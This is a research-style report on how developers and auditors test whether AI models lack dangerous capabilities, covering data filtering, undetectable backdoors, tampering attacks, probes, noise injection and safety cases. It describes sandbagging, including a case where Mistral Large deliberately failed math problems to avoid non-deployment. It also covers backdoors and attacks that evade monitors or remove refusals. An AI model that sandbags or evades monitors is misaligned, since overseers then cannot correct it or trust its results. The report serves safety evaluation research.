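The choice of subject may matter too. Medicine is broad, and much of its language also appears in the biology text that remained. Many WMDP questions concern narrower facts that a model is less likely to learn from general text.

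Model size is a less convincing explanation. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest and largest models needed almost the same amount of training to undo document filtering. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller amount of hostile training relative to their original training, which suggests that O'Brien and colleagues' models should have been easier to attack.

Even the two medical studies disagree on how much harder token removal is to undo than document filtering. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that it takes about nine times as much fine-tuning, while Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of about two. A developer therefore can't apply a published resistance figure to its own model. It has to run the fine-tuning attack itself, preferably measuring success on tasks that resemble the dangerous one.

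### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but none of the defenses withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, the researchers likewise trained the model on biology and gave it a web browser. A claim that a filtered model lacks a capability therefore has to specify whether the budget includes search tools and documents, because V(B), the best score possible within the budget, may be much higher with them.

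O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model offers limited uplift when its user could find the same information with a search engine. This argument is reasonable for questions that a single abstract answers. It is less reassuring for a model that can find and combine dozens of papers a novice would struggle to understand, an ability their test didn't measure.

The weakness could also be useful. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers could give approved researchers a filtered model connected to a database of sensitive biology, and withhold the database from everyone else.

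### What a filter leaves behind

No filter catches every hazardous document. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their blocklist caught about 98 percent of them. If a training set contained a million, the blocklist would miss 20,000, nearly as many as the papers they trained their models on in an attack. Their models withstood that attack, but a larger model might learn more from each document.

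The 98 percent figure is also weak evidence of how well the filter works on ordinary web pages. The researchers labeled only pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so their test could not measure how many hazardous pages the blocklist missed. They also built the filter from the papers behind the WMDP questions. It may therefore do better on this benchmark than on dangerous topics that those papers don't cover.

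A model can learn something from small fragments in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in the English documents it was trained on. In their own experiments, filtering became much less effective when they added a few errors to the labels. They could compensate by removing more text, but this also hurt the model's performance on other subjects.

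A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. Researchers could still predict virulence from the activations of Evo 2, the model of genetic sequences trained on filtered data, perhaps because general patterns in the remaining sequences were informative enough. A language model that understands chemistry and biology well might also reconstruct a missing step by reasoning, as an expert might. A training record can't rule this out, because it shows only what the model read.

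Rathi and Radford think filtering would help even then, because a model that has to reason its way to a dangerous answer would produce more text for monitoring systems to inspect. GPT-6 Astra can solve fairly hard mathematics problems without written reasoning, which makes this less certain.

The experiments offer little guidance about frontier models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, and DETER's advantage over filtering grew too. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse once models can learn a dangerous ability from a few examples the filter missed. Even O'Brien and colleagues' models, the largest in the three studies, were weaker than other open-weight models of similar size.

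### Knowledge and skill

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works on precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies. They discuss other research in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behavior.

None of the three studies tested whether filtering can remove hacking skills. This may be harder because an attacker needs to read code, find mistakes in it and use standard tools, all of which programmers also do. A filter strict enough to remove these abilities would probably make the model a poor programmer. Unlearning caused a similar problem in Yi-34B by damaging its knowledge of ordinary computer security.

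Models can also acquire skills through practice, without a document that explains the solution. OpenAI, for example, used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on hacking exercises. A record of a model's training text would miss skills acquired this way. To support a claim about a model's cyberattack ability, the record would have to include the tasks the developer trained it on and any outputs from other models used as training data.

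### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers already use a basic form of data filtering for safety. They cite Anthropic's *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that filtering can effectively suppress knowledge related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers that mentioned filtering their training data, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had given precise details of what they removed, how they identified it, how much they removed or how they checked the result. Without these details, an outsider can't estimate how much hazardous material remained, so a company's statement that it filtered its data should change their belief about whether the model has a dangerous capability very little.

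An auditor with access to the training data could search it for hazardous documents and measure the filter's error rate on a random sample, including documents the filter had passed. The auditor would also need to confirm that the company had used only this data to train the model it plans to release. An evaluator who can only send the model prompts can do none of this and has to rely on the company's account.

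## What does access to weights and activations add?

An evaluator who can't inspect the training data may still get access to the trained network's weights and activations. The evaluator can then examine what the network computes, or change the network and see how it behaves. Testers who can only send prompts can do neither, and their method has a limit that more testing can't remove.

Any finite set of prompts and answers is consistent with many different models. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task unless the prompt contains one particular string of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 such strings, so a tester who sent a trillion prompts would almost certainly miss it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) notes that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional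 assumptions. The statistical bounds described earlier rest on one such assumption, that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) studies a model that behaves unsafely only in situations that testers rarely sample. If each of m tests has probability ε of hitting such a situation, the expected number of hits is mε. When mε is around one or lower, no analysis of the answers can reliably estimate the risk, even if testers choose each prompt based on earlier answers. The paper also proves that, in its mathematical model, examining the network's internals makes a reliable estimate possible. But that can't hold for every network, because cryptographers have shown how to build networks whose hidden behavior is undetectable even to people who have the weights.

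### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows how to add one to any classifier using digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The altered network treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output. Otherwise the network behaves exactly as before.

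According to the theorem, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help a tester produce new ones. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

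The theorem concerns classifiers, but a developer could in principle make a language model's dangerous skill depend on the same check. The model would then show the skill only to someone who could sign the prompt, and no feasible amount of prompting would distinguish it from a model without the skill.

Access to the weights helps somewhat in this case because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the signature check from someone reading the network. An inspector might notice the check but still couldn't trigger the backdoor without the key.

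Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a narrower result for testers with full access, including the weights and training data. It covers simple networks with one hidden layer, where the developer draws that layer's weights at random and never trains them. An attacker can plant a backdoor by drawing these weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. For one type of network, distinguishing them from ordinary random weights would require solving lattice problems, which are hard enough that cryptographers use them to build encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Developers of language models train all the layers, and the paper left open whether such a backdoor would survive that training. The result shows that having the weights is not always enough to detect a backdoor, but it is only weak evidence about how well inspection would work on a language model.

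Ordinary training also seems unable to produce backdoors this strong. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. Because the attacker's procedure teaches a model to recognize triggers from labeled examples, a defender with the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and reconstruct the trigger condition. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

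However, an evaluator who has never seen the trigger has no labeled examples of it. The argument also does not cover attackers who write the mechanism directly into the weights. It suggests that someone would have to build a cryptographic backdoor deliberately, so these theorems matter most when the evaluator distrusts the developer.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it, even with only black-box access. Their methods depend on known properties of the correct answers, and such properties are hard to specify for open-ended text.

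### Models that pass every static audit

Prompting and simple inspection can also miss a less exotic kind of hidden behavior. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built altered versions of three small safety-trained models and compared each with its original in static audits, which observe a model without changing it. The audits included harmless questions, direct harmful requests, harmful requests wrapped in known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), and a probe that read the models' activations.

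No audit consistently separated the altered models from the originals. The researchers then searched for a small change to the activations of one middle layer that would make each model comply with a harmful request. They also fine-tuned the models on harmful examples and counted the training steps needed to reach 80 percent compliance.

| Model | Complied with direct harmful requests | Complied after a small change to activations | Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance |
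|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% → 0% | 3% → 54% | 10 → 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% → 0% | 9% → 86% | 17 → 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% → 5% | 48% → 82% | 25 → 5 |

Random changes of the same size produced compliance on at most 12 percent of prompts, so the altered models were not simply fragile. An automated search for jailbreak text also succeeded more often on the altered Llama model than on the original, at 52 percent of requests compared with 16 percent. But that search uses gradients, so a tester with only an API couldn't have run it directly on the model.

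The experiment proves that such models can exist, but not that they are common. Jiang and colleagues ran the same tests on four released models with safety training and found no large effect in any of them. The clearest sign of an effect came from Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 requests when they pushed its activations in a harmful direction and 8 of 60 when they pushed them in a random direction.

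The experiment is also about compliance. The original models learned to comply within 25 training steps, so they could probably already write much of what they refused to write. A developer who tests a helpful-only model has already dealt with refusals, and needs to know whether a model can also pass tests of knowledge and skill without being safe.

### Tampering with unlearned models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on hazardous biology knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each method as the unlearning progressed. Adding one model released by other researchers gave them 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks and measured success on the WMDP biology questions.

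Five of the attacks searched for text to add to the prompt. Each had to find one piece of text that worked for all the questions, so it couldn't succeed by forcing a particular answer to a particular question. The other six were tampering tests, which change a model's weights or activations and then observe its behavior. Two perturbed the model's activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on either harmless text or biology papers.

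The table shows the best version from each method, judged by how much hazardous knowledge it lost and how much general ability it kept. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, and guessing would score 25.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
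| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 |

Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, had the best overall score for unlearning. Prompt attacks raised the model's test score for the targeted knowledge by only 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. A black-box tester, who would have seen only the first result, would have had good reason to think the knowledge was gone.

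Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. Some of those examples were biology papers, which could have taught the models a little biology. But a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one step is very unlikely to teach a model that much.

TAR was the only method that resisted fine-tuning, with only one of nine setups raising its score by more than 10 points. However, the TAR model could barely write fluent answers, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original. A model damaged this badly may be hard to attack because it has little ability left to recover.

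### Tampering as a stress test for closed models

Che and colleagues argue that tampering with a model is a useful test even when a company keeps the weights secret, so that outsiders can send prompts but can't fine-tune. They draw an analogy to engineers, who design a building to bear several times the load they expect because they can't foresee every load. Evaluators can't foresee every prompt, but they can check whether the model still fails under tampering, which is a stronger tool than prompting.

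This works only if tampering usually brings out at least as much of the capability as the best prompt would. In the experiment, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The developers of the unlearning methods had not trained against these prompt attacks, so the researchers treated the attacks as stand-ins for ones nobody has thought of yet. As a stricter check, team members from AISI ran a private prompt attack that the rest of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

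Models that recovered more knowledge after milder tampering, in which researchers deleted some weights or trained them on harmless text, tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. This correlation was weaker for AISI's private attack. Three factors accounted for 89 percent of the variation in success across all attacks and models, which suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses.

Fine-tuning usually gave a score v at least as high as the prompt attacks did. If v is still below the danger level, that is some evidence, though not proof, that V(B), the best possible score for a user who can only write prompts, is below it too. The private attack beat fine-tuning on 5 of 65 models, about 8 percent. The 65 models also all derive from one Llama model and mostly come in groups of eight from the same unlearning method, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would.

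The relationship also might not hold in other settings. Prompting worked better than fine-tuning on Niyigaba and colleagues' password-locked models, and in the auditing game, training Oak on the wrong tasks did not unlock its hacking ability. A few steps of fine-tuning also wouldn't supply facts that a user could put in the prompt. Testers should therefore combine tampering with strong prompts, tools and documents.

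A developer could also deliberately make a network resist fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into a slightly deeper one that gives identical answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the training objective. A tester who fine-tuned it would see no improvement and might conclude that the capability was absent. The conversion is easy to notice, because the gradients would be exactly zero and the model couldn't learn even harmless tasks. Testers should check that their training can teach the model something before they give a failure much weight. A defense that blocked learning only in dangerous subjects would be harder to detect.

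### Refusals under heavier tampering

Later work has tampered with more models, though mostly to remove refusals. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defenses. For each pair of model and attack, it tried 40 training setups and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10 percent. It graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were.

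Every model could reach a harmfulness score above 0.74. In preliminary tests, two larger models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.88 and 0.93, so size offered no obvious protection. The researchers also applied seven published defenses to three models, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks. Some defenses worked against a weak attack. One cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker used at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data, but it did almost nothing against a full-strength attack.

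Without the limit on lost knowledge, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced a model whose general knowledge score had dropped from 59 to 18 percent. That model would comply with dangerous requests but might be too incompetent to help anyone carry them out. An evaluator who tampers with a model and then sees it fail a dangerous task should likewise check that the tampering hasn't damaged it.

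Hossain and colleagues also note that papers proposing defenses often report the defenses withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defended models last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. This is a reason to be cautious about defenses that only their inventors have tested, such as RepSelect.

The benchmark shows that removing refusals from an open-weight model takes few resources. It provides much less evidence about missing knowledge, because Hossain and colleagues did not study models whose developers had filtered the training data to keep knowledge out.

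### What a probe would have to show

Changing a model and testing it again still gives evaluators only a list of failed attempts to elicit the capability. Inspecting its weights and activations could in principle provide stronger evidence, if it showed that the model lacks what the task requires.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum w·h + b of one layer's activations h and classifies the input by whether the result is above a threshold. Researchers train the weights w and the constant b on labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. In the auditing game, probes picked out one of the sandbaggers more clearly than prompting did, but gave false alarms on harmless models.

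Casper and colleagues explain how a probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal representations, could support a claim that the model doesn't do something. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to flatter the user's politics. If no probe could predict from the model's representations whether the user had said they were liberal or conservative, the model would have nothing to base the adjustment on. That would be stronger evidence that it doesn't flatter users this way than a set of answers that looked unbiased.

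The argument requires that *no* classifier could find the information, but auditors can only show that the classifiers they trained did not find it. Testers have the same difficulty with prompts. RMU, for example, withstood its developers' probes but not Łucki and colleagues' later attacks.

Jiang and colleagues give a similar warning about probes trained to recognize unsafe behavior. They trained a probe on the original models to tell refusals from compliant answers, and it remained almost perfectly accurate on the altered models. It correctly identified their refusals but didn't show how little it would take to make the models stop refusing. Other researchers have had more success, for example in detecting models with planted backdoors. But as Jiang and colleagues note, attackers can also train a model to fool a monitor that reads its activations.

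Probes also share a sampling problem with behavioral tests, because activations show only what a network computes on a particular input. If a model uses a skill only when its prompt contains a trigger, the skill may leave no trace in the activations on any other prompt. The skill is still stored in the weights, but probes measure only activations.

To prove with a probe that a model lacks a capability, evaluators would need to know that any model with the capability would show it in its activations on the prompts they use, in a form the probe can read, even if someone had tried to hide it. They can test this on models they build with hidden skills, but the results support the claim only for similar ways of hiding skills. For cyberattacks, it is also unclear what the probe should look for, because an attack draws on many ordinary programming skills over hundreds of steps.

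An auditor who fully understood how a network works could avoid these problems by predicting its behavior on whole classes of inputs, including untested ones. Casper and colleagues cite thorough analyses of this kind for networks that perform simple tasks, but call scaling them up an open challenge. Partial methods can list some of the concepts a large model represents. Finding a dangerous concept on the list would be informative, but because the list is incomplete, failing to find one would not be.

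### Adding noise to the weights

Evaluators can use noise injection to look for suppressed abilities even if they don't understand the network or have good demonstrations to train on. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random numbers to a model's weights and tested it again. Noise should almost always lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. If a model is sandbagging, noise may disrupt its tendency to underperform before it destroys the underlying skill, and so raise the score.

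They tried 100 levels of noise with five random draws at each, and divided the best score by the score without noise. For models performing normally, the average ratio was between 1 and 1.14, depending on the model and test. For sandbagging models, including models instructed to do badly and password-locked models without their password, it was between 1.18 and 10.3.

In the most realistic case, nobody told the model to underperform. During a mathematics test, Mistral Large found a note saying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well. It answered 20 of 30 problems correctly, and it wrote in some of its reasoning that it was failing on purpose. With the right noise added to its weights, it answered all 30 correctly and stopped mentioning the note.

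The largest ratios exaggerate how much ability the method recovers. A model told to choose wrong answers can score far below chance on multiple-choice questions, so noise that made it guess would multiply its score. Guessing can't explain the Mistral result, because those mathematics problems had no options to choose from. But that is a single case with 30 problems, and Tice and colleagues say it is unclear how well the method would work on sandbagging learned in training. In the later auditing game, noise did not reliably reveal sandbagging.

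If adding noise to a model's weights greatly improves its performance, that is a good reason to investigate the model, but the lack of such an improvement is weak evidence that no capability is hidden. To prove that a capability is absent, evaluators would have to know that noise always disrupts underperformance before it disrupts skill. Tice and colleagues expect this to be less likely on difficult tasks, where the skill may be more fragile. These tasks matter most for claims about dangerous capabilities.

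### How much access auditors should have

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors should have white-box access, even to models that the public can use only through an API. One of their reasons is that white-box access to open models already helps people attack closed ones. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to find an attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed one. An auditor with the closed model's own gradients could search for attacks more efficiently.

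"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also recommends giving auditors "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the developer's training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Auditors could then check claims about data filtering, and they wouldn't have to work out from scratch how to fine-tune the model well, which can take weeks. The paper recommends that published audits state what access the auditors had.

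The main objection to giving auditors access to the weights is that each person with access is another possible source of a leak, which could expose trade secrets and give malicious users a model that nobody can withdraw. The paper *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and says it avoids some of these risks. It also notes that black-box results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, unlike results from a modified model. It leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access.

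Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk of leaks:

- Developers could let auditors run their own analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock model.
- Auditors could work in secure rooms at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors to nuclear sites.
- Contracts and laws could impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

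These measures have gaps. Some outputs that seem harmless, such as certain combinations of weights and activations, might let someone reconstruct the model, and designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem. It is also unclear whether a company could enforce its security rules on visiting auditors as strictly as on its own staff. But the company already trusts many employees with the same secrets, even though competitors regularly try to hire them.

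Auditors testing whether a model lacks a capability can get much of the demonstrated benefit of access to weights without seeing them. The fine-tuning attacks in Che and colleagues' study recovered far more knowledge than prompts did, and an auditor could run attacks like these through an interface that accepts training examples and returns the changed model's answers. OpenAI was offering customers this kind of access to GPT-3.5 in 2023. The developer would have to accept hazardous training data from the auditor and secure the resulting model, which might be more dangerous than the one under review. But the weights would never leave the developer's servers, so fear of a leak is a weaker reason to refuse fine-tuning access than to refuse full white-box access.

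## How do developers argue that a model is incapable?

However much access evaluators had, the developer must use their results to decide whether to release the model. Other industries make such decisions using a safety case, usually defined as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965.

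The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model is safe because it couldn't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* observes that anyone who cites capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making this argument. Writing it out makes it easier to see where it could fail.

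### A worked case in cybersecurity

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lays out an inability argument about cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to check.

The developer first lists the routes to harm, each a combination of attacker, method and target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer has to test at least the easiest routes, assuming that if a model can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption is less certain for a language model than for a person, because a model can fail at an easy task and still succeed at a hard one.

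Nobody can list attacks that don't resemble any known attack, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline quickly to deal with them. They acknowledge that harm could come faster than the developer can respond, and that commercial incentives discourage a shutdown.

The developer then chooses proxy tasks. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles where the player finds a hidden string of text. One set tests finding flaws and the other exploiting them. To set a passing score, the developer measures how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. The model counts as incapable if it can't raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level.

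Testers next try to elicit the capability. Modest effort may be enough to match a weak attacker, but matching a strong one requires the best available prompts, tools, harnesses and fine-tuning. Testers keep improving these on a separate set of practice tasks until they see no more failures with trivial causes and further work brings little benefit. If the model still fails, independent reviewers check the transcripts for errors. Testers must also make enough attempts for the failures to count as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

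Finally, the developer sets the danger threshold low enough to leave a safety margin. Goemans and colleagues suggest this because some attackers will keep their best methods secret, and a state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software flaws.

### The assumption behind each step

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumptions that must hold for tests like these to support a conclusion about safety. They also judge whether developers could justify each assumption when the danger is misuse by people.

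| Step | What must be true | Could a developer justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to harm | Evaluators have found every route that attackers could find | Possibly, but it is hard when the attacker may be a state |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails the proxy can't do the dangerous task | Possibly, if evaluators understand the routes as well as attackers do |
| Elicitation | Evaluators get as much out of the model as attackers would | Possibly, if evaluators have access that attackers lack |
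| Margin | Warning signs appear well before the dangerous capability | Not at present, because nobody can predict the size of the gap |

They are more pessimistic about a model that causes harm on its own. It might use routes to harm that people miss, or methods that don't require the skills the proxy tasks test.

The margin has to cover two kinds of improvement. People may find better ways to use the model the developer tested, and the developer may train a stronger model before its next round of tests. Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with the second kind. Developers look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before dangerous ones, but a single underlying improvement could produce both at the same time.

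Goemans and colleagues also give no evidence for two claims in their template: that they have considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a capable model might fail them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but does not claim that it would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

### How one weak step breaks the conclusion

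The core of the argument is a deduction. If the model could carry out the attack, it would pass the proxy test. It fails the test, so it can't carry out the attack. The deduction is valid, but only the test failure is observed. The first premise is an assumption about how attacks work.

A developer might test only whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. But attackers also break into networks with stolen passwords, and a model that fails every exercise might still write a message that tricks an employee into revealing a password. The test would not measure this ability, even with perfect elicitation, thousands of attempts and a generous margin.

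The proxy task has to be a necessary step toward the dangerous capability. Goemans and colleagues ask only that performance on the proxy be correlated with the capability. A correlated task can predict well on average and still be wrong about a model that reaches the goal another way. Barnett and Thiergart's stricter requirement, that the task be necessary, better supports the inference that a model that fails the proxy lacks the capability. But few tasks are strictly necessary for something as varied as a cyberattack.

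An argument can also be doubtful even when each of its assumptions is likely to be true. Suppose it has five steps and the developer is 90 percent confident in each. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. In either case, the chance can't exceed the developer's confidence in the weakest step. If a step fails, the tests no longer support the claim that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but they recommend that later work assign probabilities and carry them through the argument.

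Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish these assumptions, justify them to outside experts, and stop developing high-risk systems if the justifications are inadequate. They think developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so their rule would probably stop much of the work on the strongest models. A regulator who considers that too restrictive could still require disclosure without requiring development to stop.

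### What happens when models pass the easy tests

An inability argument is easiest to make about a weak model, because developers only need to show that the model fails one necessary step of the dangerous task. For example, a model that can't answer textbook questions about virology can't guide someone through a difficult virology project, and a multiple-choice test that takes little effort to run is enough to show this.

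Passing a test settles much less than failing one, because a model that knows the textbook may still be unable to plan a project or notice a mistake. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing benchmarks each cover only one step of a path to misuse. Such a benchmark is good enough while models fail that step, but once they pass it, the developer has to show that they fail a later one.

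Later steps are harder to test. The tests take longer and need experts as participants or graders, so testers collect far fewer results. Grading also depends more on judgment, because an original research plan has no answer key. When nearly every model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test is saturated and can no longer support a claim of inability. The developer then has to rely on the slower tests that need experts, just as the model gets close to the danger level, where errors matter most.

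The AI Security Institute similarly considers the argument in its own template good for models with low enough capabilities. It says confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because doubts about the proxy tasks, the threshold and sandbagging then matter more.

*Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that by early 2026 the model had saturated many concrete evaluations, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgment calls. The company's revised safety policy also put less emphasis on tests that rule a capability in or out, and more on overall assessments of risk.

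### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes tests of whether the model could help people acquire biological weapons, including trials with human participants, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and knowledge questions. Anthropic said it could not rule out this capability, though it did not conclude that the model had it.

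That wording puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, so inconclusive evidence leads to more protection. But the release still depended on a negative finding, because releasing the model with only ASL-3 protections made sense only if it fell short of the more serious level, ASL-4. Anthropic tested for ASL-4, which the card also covers, with a further round of expert red-teaming, among other methods.

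Anthropic's later decisions follow the same pattern. The company treats the lower threshold as reached and makes the inability argument about the next one.

### Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5

By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons.

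In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident about whether a model passes CB-1, so it conservatively treats Mythos 5.1 as passing. It concludes, mainly from work with human experts, that the model doesn't reach CB-2.

In the red-teaming, experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated how much it contributed, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. But because the three chemists disagreed so much, their ratings provide little evidence about what a fourth would find.

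Another exercise tested more directly whether the model could replace specialists. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

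This result weakens the negative finding more than it supports it. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, agreed that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Specialists kept a modest advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model missed. With only five teams, the exercise could not have reliably measured a small difference in either direction.

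The finding therefore rests mostly on weaknesses reviewers observed. Mythos 5.1 rarely had original ideas, judged strategy poorly, overstated what its plans could achieve and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. These are plausible reasons why it couldn't replace a leading specialist. However, participants generally used an earlier helpful-only version, and Anthropic says some of these weaknesses may be more pronounced in it. Part of the evidence for inability may therefore be specific to that version.

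Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same two conclusions. It argues that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1.

### Arguing by comparison

A comparison with an earlier model can be sound. If the earlier model lacks a capability and the new one is weaker in every relevant way, the new one probably lacks it too. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026 about Claude Sonnet 5, which did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research ability. In July, Anthropic supported its findings on Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

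Comparison with an earlier model judged incapable is weaker evidence when the new model is slightly stronger. Mythos 5.1 showed modest gains over Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. Suppose the danger level is 100, the first model is at 90, and each of the next three is 4 points stronger than the last. Each comparison shows only a modest change, but the fourth model is at 102, past the danger level. The argument also depends on how clear the finding on the first model was, and in June 2026 Anthropic had called its negative finding on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on earlier models.

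Persistent weaknesses are better evidence because they concern the new model directly. For Opus 5.5, they probably carry more weight than the comparison does.

### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the cyber threshold above High in its safety framework. On September 1, it rated the model Critical in a post titled *Path to Astra*.

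OpenAI never concluded that Astra was incapable. In August it lacked enough evidence to do so, and it treated that lack as a reason for caution. By September it had concluded that the model was at the threshold, so any argument for releasing it had to depend on safeguards and limits on access.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 instead reports "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. A company that sees no indication of a capability may have the same evidence as one that can't rule it out. But inconclusive tests lead to more protection under OpenAI's August wording and not under Anthropic's. This shows how much depends on the burden of proof, though not that either company reached the wrong conclusion, since they define their thresholds differently.

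### Mythos 5.2

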